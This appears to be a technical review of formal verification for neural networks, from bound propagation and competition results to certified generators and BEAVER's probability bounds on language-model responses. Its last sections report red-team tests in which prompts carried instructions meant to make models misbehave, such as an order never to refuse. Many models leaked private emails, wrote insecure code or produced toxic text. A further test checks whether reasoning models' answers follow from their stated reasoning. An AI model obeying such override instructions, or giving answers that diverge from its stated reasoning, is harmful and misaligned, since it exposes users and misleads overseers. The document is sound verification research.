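Loose bounds get looser as they pass through more layers. Take two numbers $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, and a layer that replaces them with $x+y$ and $x-y$. Two such layers produce $2x$ and $2y$, which lie between −2 and 2, but interval propagation gives −4 to 4. After 20 layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges. Linear bounds avoid this loss because they keep each value as a formula in $x$ and $y$, but each uncertain neuron adds error that carries into the ranges of later layers.

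Whether splitting the inputs is practical depends on how many there are. Halving each input's range once creates 32 boxes for a network with five inputs and more than $10^{900}$ for a small colour picture with 3,072 values. PyRAT, another competition tool, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks. A large network can still be practical to verify if it has few inputs. In 2025, three tools settled all 21 properties of the car-camera GAN, which has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

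A larger input set usually makes more neurons uncertain. If $z$ in the running example ranges only from 0.6 to 1, both neurons are always on and the linear bound is exact without splitting.

Training also affects how long verification takes. Certified training rewards a network for having bounds that a verifier can prove, as well as for giving correct answers. In tests described by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 properties on each of six image classifiers trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. For one pair of networks, it timed out on 6.6% of properties when pixel values could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, and on 1.3% when they could change by up to 8. The second network had fewer timeouts despite its larger input set, probably because its training had produced fewer uncertain neurons. It was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 57% compared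 with 84%.

### What the competition tools can handle

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Every tool ran on a single rented machine with at most 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

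| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 111 s | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Tiny ImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
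| VGG-16 picture classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every property posed for it. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, whereas the organisers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy problems.

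Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. The 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, each have 300 neurons and five inputs. Verifying a property of these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds to prove a property and less than half a second to refute one.

Progress on harder networks was slower over the past year. On Tiny ImageNet, α,β-CROWN settled 175 of 200 problems in 2025 and 177 in 2026. On the vision transformers, the number fell from 125 to 123.

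SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of how much the advanced techniques contribute. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation with optimised slopes, and stops if neither settles the problem. It settled 1,551 problems, or 46%, although it ran without a graphics processor. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it.

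### When verifiers give wrong answers

A verifier is a program, and it can have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 false properties in which the α,β-CROWN team had hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these properties as proved, and another tool, CORA, reported 18.

The organisers' count of errors depended on rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a requirement on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the competition twice. When they required an exact violation, they counted 5 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and 2 for CORA. With a tolerance of one millionth, they counted 17 and 20. The increases of 12 and 18 match the numbers of false properties that the two tools had reported as proved.

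One remedy for bugs is to have the verifier output its proof so that a much smaller program can check it. The organisers hope to require this eventually. A checked proof would still describe the network in real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters for a cheaper kind of certificate. It relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast an output can change: moving the input by a distance $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $L\varepsilon$. A classifier's answer is safe from any change of size $\varepsilon$ if its leading class is ahead by a margin $m$ with

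$$m > L\varepsilon.$$

The constant is usually the product of limits for the separate layers, which can make it loose. In the running example the product is 2 and $G(0)=0.5$, so the upper bound is 2.5, which is looser than the bound from plain intervals. But the check takes milliseconds, and Murray notes that recent work has applied the method to networks with billions of parameters.

Murray examined a certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray had formally verified. It calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. It still issued false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for changes between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ in size, far too small to matter in practice. A search among ordinary test pictures found no false certificates at the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3.

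Murray got a different result after altering the weights to magnify rounding errors while leaving the real-number function almost unchanged. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 7.9% of those for a set of colour photographs. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. Rounding is therefore a serious concern when an attacker may have supplied the weights, though a minor one for a network from a trusted developer.

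### Proofs that account for rounding

Running the verifier at higher precision does not solve this problem, because the deployed network still rounds. The verifier has to include the network's own rounding in the proof. In outline, Murray does this by strengthening the test to

$$m > L\varepsilon + D,$$

where $D$ limits how much rounding can affect the comparison between classes for any input within distance $\varepsilon$. Extra conditions rule out numbers too large for the computer to store. The stricter test certifies fewer inputs, but the loss was small for every model except the one for colour photographs, and measurements from a high-precision run before deployment recovered most of that loss. It rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted, and still took only milliseconds per input.

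A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. The method also covers only fully connected networks with activation functions, such as ReLU, that cause no rounding.

Parallel hardware adds a further difficulty because it may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation with outward rounding covers the deployed result if the order that produces the most extreme value is known. That order is generally unknown, and they argue that covering every possible order takes much more computation. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because its rounding errors have known limits.

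Rounding also affects certificates for models whose weights are secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an outsider that its network passed a check without revealing the weights. The cryptography uses whole numbers from a finite set, so it can only approximate fractions, and it loses more precision than normal computer arithmetic. *Azkaban* (2026), by Baluta and colleagues, identifies an overlooked soundness gap in earlier protocols and presents a version of interval propagation that is sound end to end in this arithmetic. The system handles fully connected and convolutional networks, and is up to 100 times faster than the best earlier protocol for certifying fairness.

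### Quantised and fine-tuned networks

A certificate applies to one exact set of weights. Developers often quantise a finished network, which means storing its numbers in a coarser format to save memory and time. Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.3. Both 0.5s in the running example then become 0.6, and for $z$ above 0.6 the network computes

$$(z+0.6)-(z-0.6)=1.2,$$

which breaks the requirement that the original network satisfied. Real formats are much finer, but real networks have millions of numbers to round. The straightforward solution is to quantise first and verify the result. That can be difficult in itself: for three traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all +1 or −1, no tool in the 2026 competition proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them, so at most nine were true.

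Fine-tuning (training a finished network further on new data) has the same effect on a certificate. If it changed both 0.5s to 0.56, the example's maximum would be 1.12 and the requirement would fail. If it changed them to 0.54, the maximum would be 1.08 and the requirement would still hold, but the old proof would not show that it holds.

If the proved maximum is below the limit, the guarantee can also cover small changes to the network. The original example has a proved maximum of 1 and a limit of 1.1. Changing each 0.5 by at most $e$ changes the output by at most $2e$, so the guarantee still holds if $e \le 0.05$. The latest version of NNV can analyse ranges of weights, so it can be used to certify every network with weights in those ranges at once. For models that developers update regularly, Dolcetti and colleagues suggest incremental verification, which reuses earlier work instead of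 restarting the proof after every change.

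## What has been proved about image and trajectory generators?

Researchers have proved properties of networks that generate faces, camera views and short robot routes. Each proof covers a small part of the latent space, such as the line between two faces or a box around one good route. Most of these networks produce their output in a single pass. Diffusion models run the network many times, and the few proofs about them require a lot of computation.

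### Bounding the chance of failure

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues found a way to bound a failure probability without cutting the latent space into many boxes. Their decoder $f(x,z)$ takes a known input $x$ and a Gaussian latent input $z$, and it fails when a chosen linear expression in its output, $c^\top f(x,z)+d$, reaches zero. They compute a linear upper bound on that expression,

$$c^\top f(x,z)+d \;\le\; g+\nu^\top z,$$

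which holds for every $x$ in a stated set and every $z$ in a stated box. A failure inside the box is possible only if $\nu^\top z \ge -g$. Since $\nu^\top z$ is a Gaussian number with standard deviation $\|\nu\|$, the probability of that is easy to look up:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \;\le\; \Pr\!\left[N \ge \frac{-g}{\|\nu\|}\right] + \Pr[z \text{ outside the box}],$$

where $N$ is a standard Gaussian variable. With one latent coordinate, $g=-3$, $\|\nu\|=1$ and a box from −4 to 4, the two terms are 0.135% and 0.006%. Gradient descent adjusts the box and the linear bound together to make the sum as small as possible.

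Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a neural process, a model that predicts a whole curve from a few known points. The training curves were cumulative distribution functions, which rise from 0 to 1 and never fall. For inputs in windows of width 0.02, the method computed limits that the prediction stays within with probability at least 99%. The limits generally rose from left to right, as they should, but this does not prove that each sampled curve rises. The decoder had only three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the researchers left GANs and more complex VAEs for later work.

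### Paths through latent space

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev verified much larger networks in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* by restricting the latent input to a line segment. Their encoder turns a photograph of a face and its mirror image into two latent points, and decoding the points in between gives pictures of the head at intermediate angles. A separate network, the attribute detector, checks each picture for 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young". Turning the head should not change any of these, so the aim was to prove that the detector's outputs stay the same along the whole segment. The decoder and detector together have 98,804 neurons.

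Methods based on convex sets fail on this problem because a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. A set that includes both end pictures must also include their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like two faces superimposed. The verifier has to check this average even though the generator never produces it. If the detector gives the wrong answer on it, a verifier using even the tightest convex set cannot prove the property.

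A verifier can avoid this problem by following the path itself. A ReLU layer bends a straight line wherever a neuron's input changes sign, so the path becomes a chain of straight pieces, which the verifier can track exactly by computing the corners. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues built a verifier called ApproxLine, which encloses runs of short neighbouring pieces in boxes and tracks the boxes with interval propagation. This is a form of abstract interpretation, which replaces a complicated set with a simpler one that contains it.

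Probabilistic abstract interpretation also records how much probability each piece or box carries. One of their small examples follows a path that reaches a ReLU layer as a chain with corners

$$(1,2),\;(-1,3),\;(-1,3.5),\;(1,4.5),\;(3.5,2).$$

The four pieces have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The ReLU layer turns negative first coordinates into 0, which results in six pieces. ApproxLine puts the first five into a box where $x_1$ runs from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 2 to 4.5. The box has probability 0.6, but ApproxLine no longer tracks how that probability is distributed inside it. The last piece is still the line segment from $(1,4.5)$ to $(3.5,2)$, with probability 0.4 spread evenly along it.

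Suppose the requirement is $x_2 > x_1$. The whole box satisfies it, and so does 70% of the last piece, so the satisfaction probability is exactly $0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.88$. Now suppose the requirement is $x_2 > 3$. Only part of the box satisfies it, as does 60% of the last piece, so the proved bounds are 0.24 and 0.84. Tracking all six pieces would give the exact answer, 0.64. ApproxLine therefore loses precision only when a box contains both points that satisfy the requirement and points that violate it.

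On 100 pairs of celebrity photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine bounded the average share of the path on which an attribute stayed correct. Its lower and upper bounds were less than 0.002 apart, and it took under 30 seconds on average. Exact tracking often ran out of graphics memory. Random sampling often hit the one-minute limit before reaching the same precision, and its bounds would have held with only 99.99% confidence. A fast convex method proved nothing, and two convex methods with greater precision also proved nothing on a handwritten-digit version of the problem.

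For one portrait and its mirror image, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the entire path. In another test, where the path added a moustache to a face, they proved that 30 attributes were unaffected and that the detector's answer for "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

These bounds are extremely tight, but they cover only blends of two particular faces. The blends form a line, which has zero probability under a Gaussian distribution in 32 or 64 dimensions, so the result does not bound how often a randomly drawn face has a fault. It also measures agreement between two networks, so a failure could come from either the generator or the detector.

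### Generators in the verification competition

The annual verification competition added a generator, the car-camera GAN, to its benchmarks in 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) states that earlier benchmarks had neglected generative networks. The GAN came in versions with convolutional or transformer layers and images 32 or 64 pixels wide.

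Two other benchmarks in the 2026 competition contain generators, according to Ladner and colleagues. One joins the runway generator of Katz and colleagues to the controller that steers the aircraft. Its four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables, and the verifier must prove that the steering command stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. In the other, a generator slants a handwritten digit by varying amounts, and the verifier must prove that a classifier still identifies the digit correctly.

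Success on these three benchmarks shows that verifiers can pass bounds through a generator when a few inputs vary over small ranges, which is much easier than covering everything the generator can produce.

### Certified guidance for route planners

Giacomarra and colleagues used temporal logic to build route planners that provably never produce an unacceptable route. Their method, certified guidance, leaves the network's weights alone and restricts its latent inputs:

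1. Draw a random latent input and move it by gradient ascent, a series of small steps that each raise the route's robustness score.
2. Put a small box around the result, extending 0.01 in every direction, and run a verifier to prove that every latent input in the box gives an acceptable route.
3. If the proof succeeds, widen the box by 0.005 in every direction and try again. Stop when the proof fails or the box meets another one.
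4. Repeat from other random starts, and then generate routes only from the certified boxes.

Because the verifier needs the generator and the specification as a single function, Giacomarra and colleagues added the temporal-logic formula to the end of the network. The combined output is 1 for an acceptable route and 0 otherwise. A box of inputs passes when the proved lower bound on this output is 1. Plain interval propagation gave bounds too loose to be useful, so they used CROWN's linear bounds. Growing the boxes evenly worked better than growing them faster in directions that improved the route's score.

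To generate a route, the modified sampler first picks a box with probability proportional to its probability under the original Gaussian. It then draws each coordinate from a Gaussian cut off at the sides of the box. The sampler never has to reject a draw, and any two latent inputs inside the boxes keep their original relative likelihood.

The method was tested on four tasks: getting through a U-shaped maze without touching the walls, turning left at a crossroads without leaving the road, reaching a goal among obstacles, and flying a drone between buildings. The table gives the share of generated routes that were acceptable. "Guided" means each route came from its own gradient search, with no proof.

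| Task | GAN, original | GAN, guided | GAN, certified | Diffusion, original | Diffusion, guided | Diffusion, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Crossroads | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obstacles | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Drone | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – | – |

A score of 1.00 is weaker evidence for guided routes than for certified ones. Giacomarra and colleagues collected 200 good routes for each entry, and 200 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.8%, at 95% confidence. For the certified generators, the verifier has proved that the failure rate is zero, at least in real-number arithmetic.

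Gradient guidance is also slow, because it solves a new optimisation problem for each route. It took about 20 minutes to produce 200 routes with a GAN and an hour with a diffusion model. The certified samplers took about half a second with the GAN and 2 seconds with the diffusion model.

Certified guidance does most of its computation in advance. Each box needs at least two rounds of verification, one for the initial box and one for the first attempt to widen it. A round takes about 2 minutes for a GAN and 120 minutes for a diffusion model. The experiments allowed up to 20 boxes per GAN and 5 per diffusion model. For a diffusion model, five boxes with two rounds each would take about 20 hours, although separate computers could work on different boxes at once.

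Each certificate also assumes a fixed starting position. A robot that starts somewhere else needs a new set of boxes, which is a serious limitation for a planner that has to respond to changing surroundings. Giacomarra and colleagues say their next goal is proofs that cover all starting conditions.

### Why diffusion models resist verification

The diffusion results in the table came from easier problems than the GAN results. Giacomarra and colleagues shortened the routes, from 24 points to 17 in the maze, and loosened the requirements so that the gradient searches could succeed. Verifying a diffusion model with only six sampling steps took about 60 times as long as verifying a GAN, so the six passes through the network explain only part of the difference.

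Repetition makes loose bounds looser. Consider a sampler with the update

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + 0.5\,v(x_i), \qquad v(x) = -x.$$

Each step halves $x$, so a number that starts between −1 and 1 ends within $\pm 1/64$ after six steps. Interval propagation treats $x_i$ and $v(x_i)$ as independent, so each step makes the interval 1.5 times wider instead of halving it. After six steps the proved range is about $\pm 11.4$, more than 700 times wider than the true range.

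Linear bounds solve this toy problem exactly, but in a real network the error from uncertain neurons carries over from each pass to the next. If each pass widened the range by 10%, the range would be 1.8 times too wide after six passes and 117 times after fifty.

The size of the latent space is another obstacle, because a diffusion model's starting noise has as many numbers as its output. For the drone's 30-point route in three dimensions, the GAN had 30 latent coordinates. A diffusion model would have needed 90, and more than six steps to produce reasonable routes, and Giacomarra and colleagues could not run that experiment. For a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture, the starting noise has 12,288 numbers, while the face decoders that Mirman and colleagues verified had 32 or 64 latent coordinates.

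Diffusion samplers normally add fresh noise at each step, which would give the verifier even more inputs. A two-dimensional route with 17 points has 34 coordinates, so with fresh noise between all six steps, its sampler would have $6 \times 34 = 204$ random inputs. Turning off this noise avoids the extra inputs but makes the routes much less varied, as Giacomarra and colleagues acknowledge.

Some methods account for randomness inside a network instead of removing it. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) bounds averages over the randomness in classifiers whose weights are random or whose neurons switch off at random. Assuming the worst value for every random quantity would give very pessimistic bounds, because those values almost never occur together. The bound on the average splits into a separate problem for each layer, and the solutions add up to a limit for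 the whole network.

For one handwritten-digit classifier with random weights, Berrada and colleagues' method raised the share of test images with a proof of robustness from 60.2% to 74.6%. On a larger network that had to recognise unfamiliar images, it raised the guaranteed score from 0 to 29%, still below the 50% that random guessing would achieve. The method also requires every random quantity to have a limited range, so they cut off the Gaussian weights at three standard deviations. A diffusion sampler's noise would have to be cut off too, and the probability excluded at each step would add up.

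### A flow policy designed for verification

Another approach is to change the model until a verifier can handle it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* for a flow model that controls a robot arm. The model takes a camera image and produces the arm's next ten commands. They wanted to limit how much those commands could change if the camera moved by up to one degree about each axis and one millimetre along it.

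They report that errors build up layer by layer when a verifier passes a set of inputs through the large networks usual in such policies. Their version uses a small network and a single flow step. It starts from 32 numbers that summarise the picture instead of from random noise, so a given picture and robot state always lead to the same commands. They also replaced smooth activation functions with ReLU, and layers whose scaling depends on the current input with layers that apply a fixed scaling.

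The verifier describes sets of values as zonotopes, which have the form

$$\{\,c + G\beta : -1 \le \beta_j \le 1\,\}.$$

Here $c$ is the centre and $G$ is a matrix. Huang and colleagues keep the same coefficients $\beta$ for $x$ and for $v(x)$ when they add the two. In the halving example, $x=\beta$ and $v(x)=-\beta$, so the sum is $0.5\beta$ and the range shrinks as it should.

Training penalised the width of the proved output range as well as mistakes in the task. The resulting range was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack search found. With three other training methods, it was more than 500 times as wide. Some of that gap may come from attacks the search missed. Still, a factor of 16 after only one flow step suggests how difficult a proof over dozens of steps would be.

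The proof starts from the 32 numbers and does not cover the larger network that computes them from the picture. Huang and colleagues estimated from examples how far a camera movement shifts those numbers. In tests with three random seeds, the estimated range contained the actual shifts for 76% to 100% of the robot's starting situations.

Their guarantee for deployment is therefore statistical. They moved the camera at random in 200 starting situations and recorded the largest change in the commands each time. The 199th smallest of those values is the limit, and the change in a new situation from the same distribution will stay within it with probability at least 99%. This method, known as conformal calibration, would work for any network. Using the verifier in training lowered the limit from 0.191 to 0.111 in the median comparison. The limit shows only that a small camera movement changes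 the commands little, so the original commands could still be unsafe.

### Theorems about the whole distribution

The large mathematical theory of diffusion models provides a different kind of result, a bound on the distance between the distribution that a sampler produces and the one it should produce. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance between paired outputs, over all ways of pairing outputs from one distribution with outputs from the other.

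Lyu and Huang (2026), in *Load-Reserve Wasserstein Propagation for Isotropic Diffusion Samplers*, prove a bound of this kind. They compare the actual sampler with an ideal one that knows the true score, the direction in which the probability density of noisy data rises fastest. If $D_t$ is an adapted version of the Wasserstein distance at time $t$, then

$$D_T \;\le\; e^{-\rho T} D_0 + \int_0^T e^{-\rho (T-t)}\,(\eta_t+\zeta_t)\,dt.$$

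Here $\eta_t$ is the error in the learned score, $\zeta_t$ is the error from using finite steps, and $\rho$ is the rate at which earlier errors shrink during sampling. If the two errors always add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the integral is at most $\varepsilon/\rho$. Early errors therefore fade as sampling continues, whereas the ranges a verifier computes tend to widen with every step.

Forgetting requires the learned sampler to pull distant points towards each other. The sampler may push nearby points apart, but this weakens the guarantee. If $A$ measures the total push and $\sigma$ is the noise level, the guaranteed rate $\rho$ contains the factor $e^{-A/(2\sigma^2)}$. With $\sigma=1$, raising $A$ from 0 to 10 divides this factor by about 148.

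A small distance between distributions can limit how many outputs are bad, though it does not show that any particular output is acceptable. Suppose every route from the ideal sampler stays at least 0.5 metres from the walls, and each generated route is paired with an ideal one, with an average distance of 0.01 metres between them. A generated route that touches a wall must differ from its partner by at least 0.5 metres. At most $0.01/0.5$, or 2%, of the generated routes can do that, since otherwise the average would be higher. If the ideal routes may pass arbitrarily close to the walls, this argument gives no limit.

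The assumptions are also hard to check for a trained network. The score error $\eta_t$ depends on the true score, which is unknown for real images or trajectories. The condition on pulling points together must hold for every pair of points, so proving it for a neural network is itself a verification problem. Lyu and Huang derive it for some structured cases, including certain mixtures of Gaussians, and suggest that verified bounds on the network could also establish it. Their theorem also requires fresh noise throughout sampling, so it does not apply to the noise-free diffusion planners that Giacomarra and colleagues certified.

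## What can be proved about a language model's outputs before release?

Language models are far larger than the generators in the previous section, yet researchers have proved bounds on the outputs of models with 70 billion parameters. They added up the exact probabilities of individual responses instead of passing ranges through the network. This works for short responses to one prompt at a time. Guarantees about longer responses or many prompts usually need statistics.

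### Bound propagation on transformers

Language models are transformers, a type of network that is hard to verify because of its attention layers. An attention layer computes how strongly each word influences every other word by multiplying numbers derived from one word by numbers derived from another. A verifier has to treat both sets of numbers as uncertain, whereas in simpler networks it multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights.

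Suppose two such numbers, $q$ and $k$, each lie between 0 and 1. Their product has two simple upper limits:

$$qk \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad qk \le k.$$

At $q=0.9$ and $k=0.2$ the product is 0.18, so the limit $k$ is nearly exact and the limit $q$ is much too high. If the values are swapped, $q$ is the better limit. An earlier verifier always used the same one. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the blend $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha k$ and searches for the best $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, much as CROWN-style verifiers search for good slopes.

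The tests used networks with one to six layers that label a sentence as positive or negative. One word at a time could vary within a small distance of its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. On the six-layer networks, the new method proved that the label stays the same over distances up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier could prove. But it was slower, averaging 16 minutes per problem on one dataset, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier verifier.

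*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops rules for tracking sets of inputs through pretrained transformers up to the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Here too, each set contains only inputs close to a given input.

Memory limits how much further this can go, because standard tools keep a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried two ways of splitting the work across two processors. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients nearly halved peak memory, but made the bounds far too loose on deeper networks. Splitting only the weights cut peak memory by 34–39% and left the bounds unchanged. They tested only fully connected and convolutional networks, the widest of which had about a billion weights.

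The main problem, which more memory would not solve, is that a language model produces text one token at a time and feeds each token back in. Tokens are discrete, so a box that contains the embeddings of two words also contains infinitely many points that represent no word, and the verifier has to prove its claim for those points too. The number of possible texts also grows by a factor of the vocabulary size at every step.

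*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier which can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every possible sequence. The paper proposes translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, a simple machine that reads text symbol by symbol and that existing algorithms can analyse. So far the translation covers only single-layer transformers, and it starts from a table with an entry for every pair of short strings. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, the table has about $10^{20}$ entries.

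### Exploring the tree of responses

If the prompt is fixed, the object to analyze is a tree of possible responses that branches at every token, rather than a range of inputs. One run of the model gives the probability of each possible next token at one branching point, and multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path.

BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, explores this tree while keeping two bounds on the satisfaction probability. The lower bound $L$ is the total probability of the responses the oracle has accepted, and the upper bound $U$ is 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved response, complete or partial. If the response is complete, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model on it once and adds a branch for each possible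 next token.

In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot for Dana's email address, and the oracle rejects any response that contains it. Responses are two words long. The first word is "Cannot" with probability 0.6, "It's" with probability 0.3, or "Ask" with probability 0.1.

| Step | Item | Probability | What happens | $L$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | Run the model: three branches | 0 | 1 |
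| 2 | Cannot | 0.60 | Run the model: "share" 0.54, "say" 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Cannot share | 0.54 | Oracle accepts | 0.54 | 1 |
| 4 | It's | 0.30 | Run the model: the address 0.24, "private" 0.06 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 5 | It's (the address) | 0.24 | Oracle rejects | 0.54 | 0.76 |

After three runs of the model, the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 0.54 and 0.76. The gap of 0.22 is the total probability of the three unresolved items: "Ask" (0.10), "Cannot say" (0.06) and "It's private" (0.06). If the developer requires at least 90% of responses to be acceptable, the search can stop, because even the upper bound is too low.

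Both bounds are valid after every step, so they remain sound if BEAVER stops early, though they are less precise. A real vocabulary would give each item over 100,000 branches, so BEAVER keeps no more than the 500 most likely and counts the probability of the rest as unresolved. When a violation is permanent, as when the beginning of a response is already toxic, BEAVER can reject every continuation at once.

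### Why it explores the likeliest items first

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this order is optimal in one sense. If a verifier must resolve everything with probability above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, and it starts from an empty tree and extends one partial response per run of the model, it cannot finish in fewer runs than BEAVER.

Extending a partial response never raises its probability, so if a partial response has probability above $\epsilon$, so do all its shorter beginnings. Every verifier has to run the model on each partial response above this threshold, and BEAVER runs it only on those.

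The same reasoning limits how many times BEAVER must run the model. A response can begin with only one partial response of a given length, so fewer than $1/\epsilon$ partial responses of each length can have probability above $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and responses of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs, regardless of the size of the vocabulary or the model.

The theorem does not rule out another verifier having a narrower gap than BEAVER after the same number of runs. Suppose a response can begin with one of two words. One has probability 0.6 and can continue in a thousand equally likely ways, while the other has probability 0.4 and always ends the response. BEAVER extends the more likely word first, and that run resolves none of the probability. A verifier that started with the less likely word would have resolved 40% of it.

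Nor does a small tolerance guarantee a small gap, because thousands of items below the tolerance can add up to a lot of probability. For a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, Wadhwa and colleagues measured this on prompts that ask for code:

| Tolerance | Average gap | Average runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance took about five times as many runs but narrowed the gap by less than 40%. If that trend continued, bringing the average gap below 0.01 would take more than 100 million runs per prompt.

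### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each:

- In the privacy task, the model must not reveal any of 3,294 real email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
- In the coding task, the model continues a C or C++ program just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. The oracle is a set of pattern-matching rules, and responses have at most 32 tokens.
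- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence in at most 32 tokens. The oracle is a toxicity classifier.

Every prompt also included instructions designed to make the model misbehave, such as an order never to refuse. A prompt counted as "risky" if BEAVER proved that the probability of an acceptable response was below 90%, "safe" if it proved that the probability was at least 90%, and undecided otherwise. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts, in that order.

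| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxicity, three of the models had at most one prompt certified safe. This was mainly due to the models' behavior rather than the verifier, which left only 18 to 38 of their prompts undecided. Non-toxic responses made up at most 24–39% of the probability on average for these models. The two Qwen3 models resisted the same instructions much better.

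A prompt can be labeled "safe" even if one response in ten is toxic. The gaps in the coding and toxicity tasks averaged roughly 0.2 to 0.4, which is too wide to prove a failure rate of one in a thousand for a typical prompt. BEAVER is therefore better at proving that a model fails often than that it rarely fails.

Wadhwa and colleagues also built a verifier that draws responses at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the same two bounds. It is also sound, but it must generate a full response on every draw, and repeated responses don't tighten the bounds. On toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as random drawing did, with less than a quarter of the runs. On code it certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy the two reached almost the same verdicts, because a few likely addresses make up most of the responses, but random drawing took 13 times as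 many runs.

BEAVER took about two minutes to process a coding or toxicity prompt and 3.5 seconds to process a privacy prompt. By processing 32 prompts at once, it finished all 300 prompts for a task in under 25 minutes, using one graphics processor, or two for the largest model. On the toxicity task, the classifier took 73% of the time.

Rounding also affects BEAVER's results. Repeating the same test on Qwen3-4B changed the verdict on three to six of the 300 prompts, because the server computed slightly different token probabilities each time. The proofs are exact for the probabilities that BEAVER receives in a given run.

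### Reasoning models

Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and people often judge a model's safety by reading the chain. Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test whether the answers follow from that reasoning. They drew 50 chains for every prompt, using two reasoning models and ten prompts each from the coding and toxicity tasks. Because the chains are too long to enumerate, BEAVER bounded only the answer after each chain.

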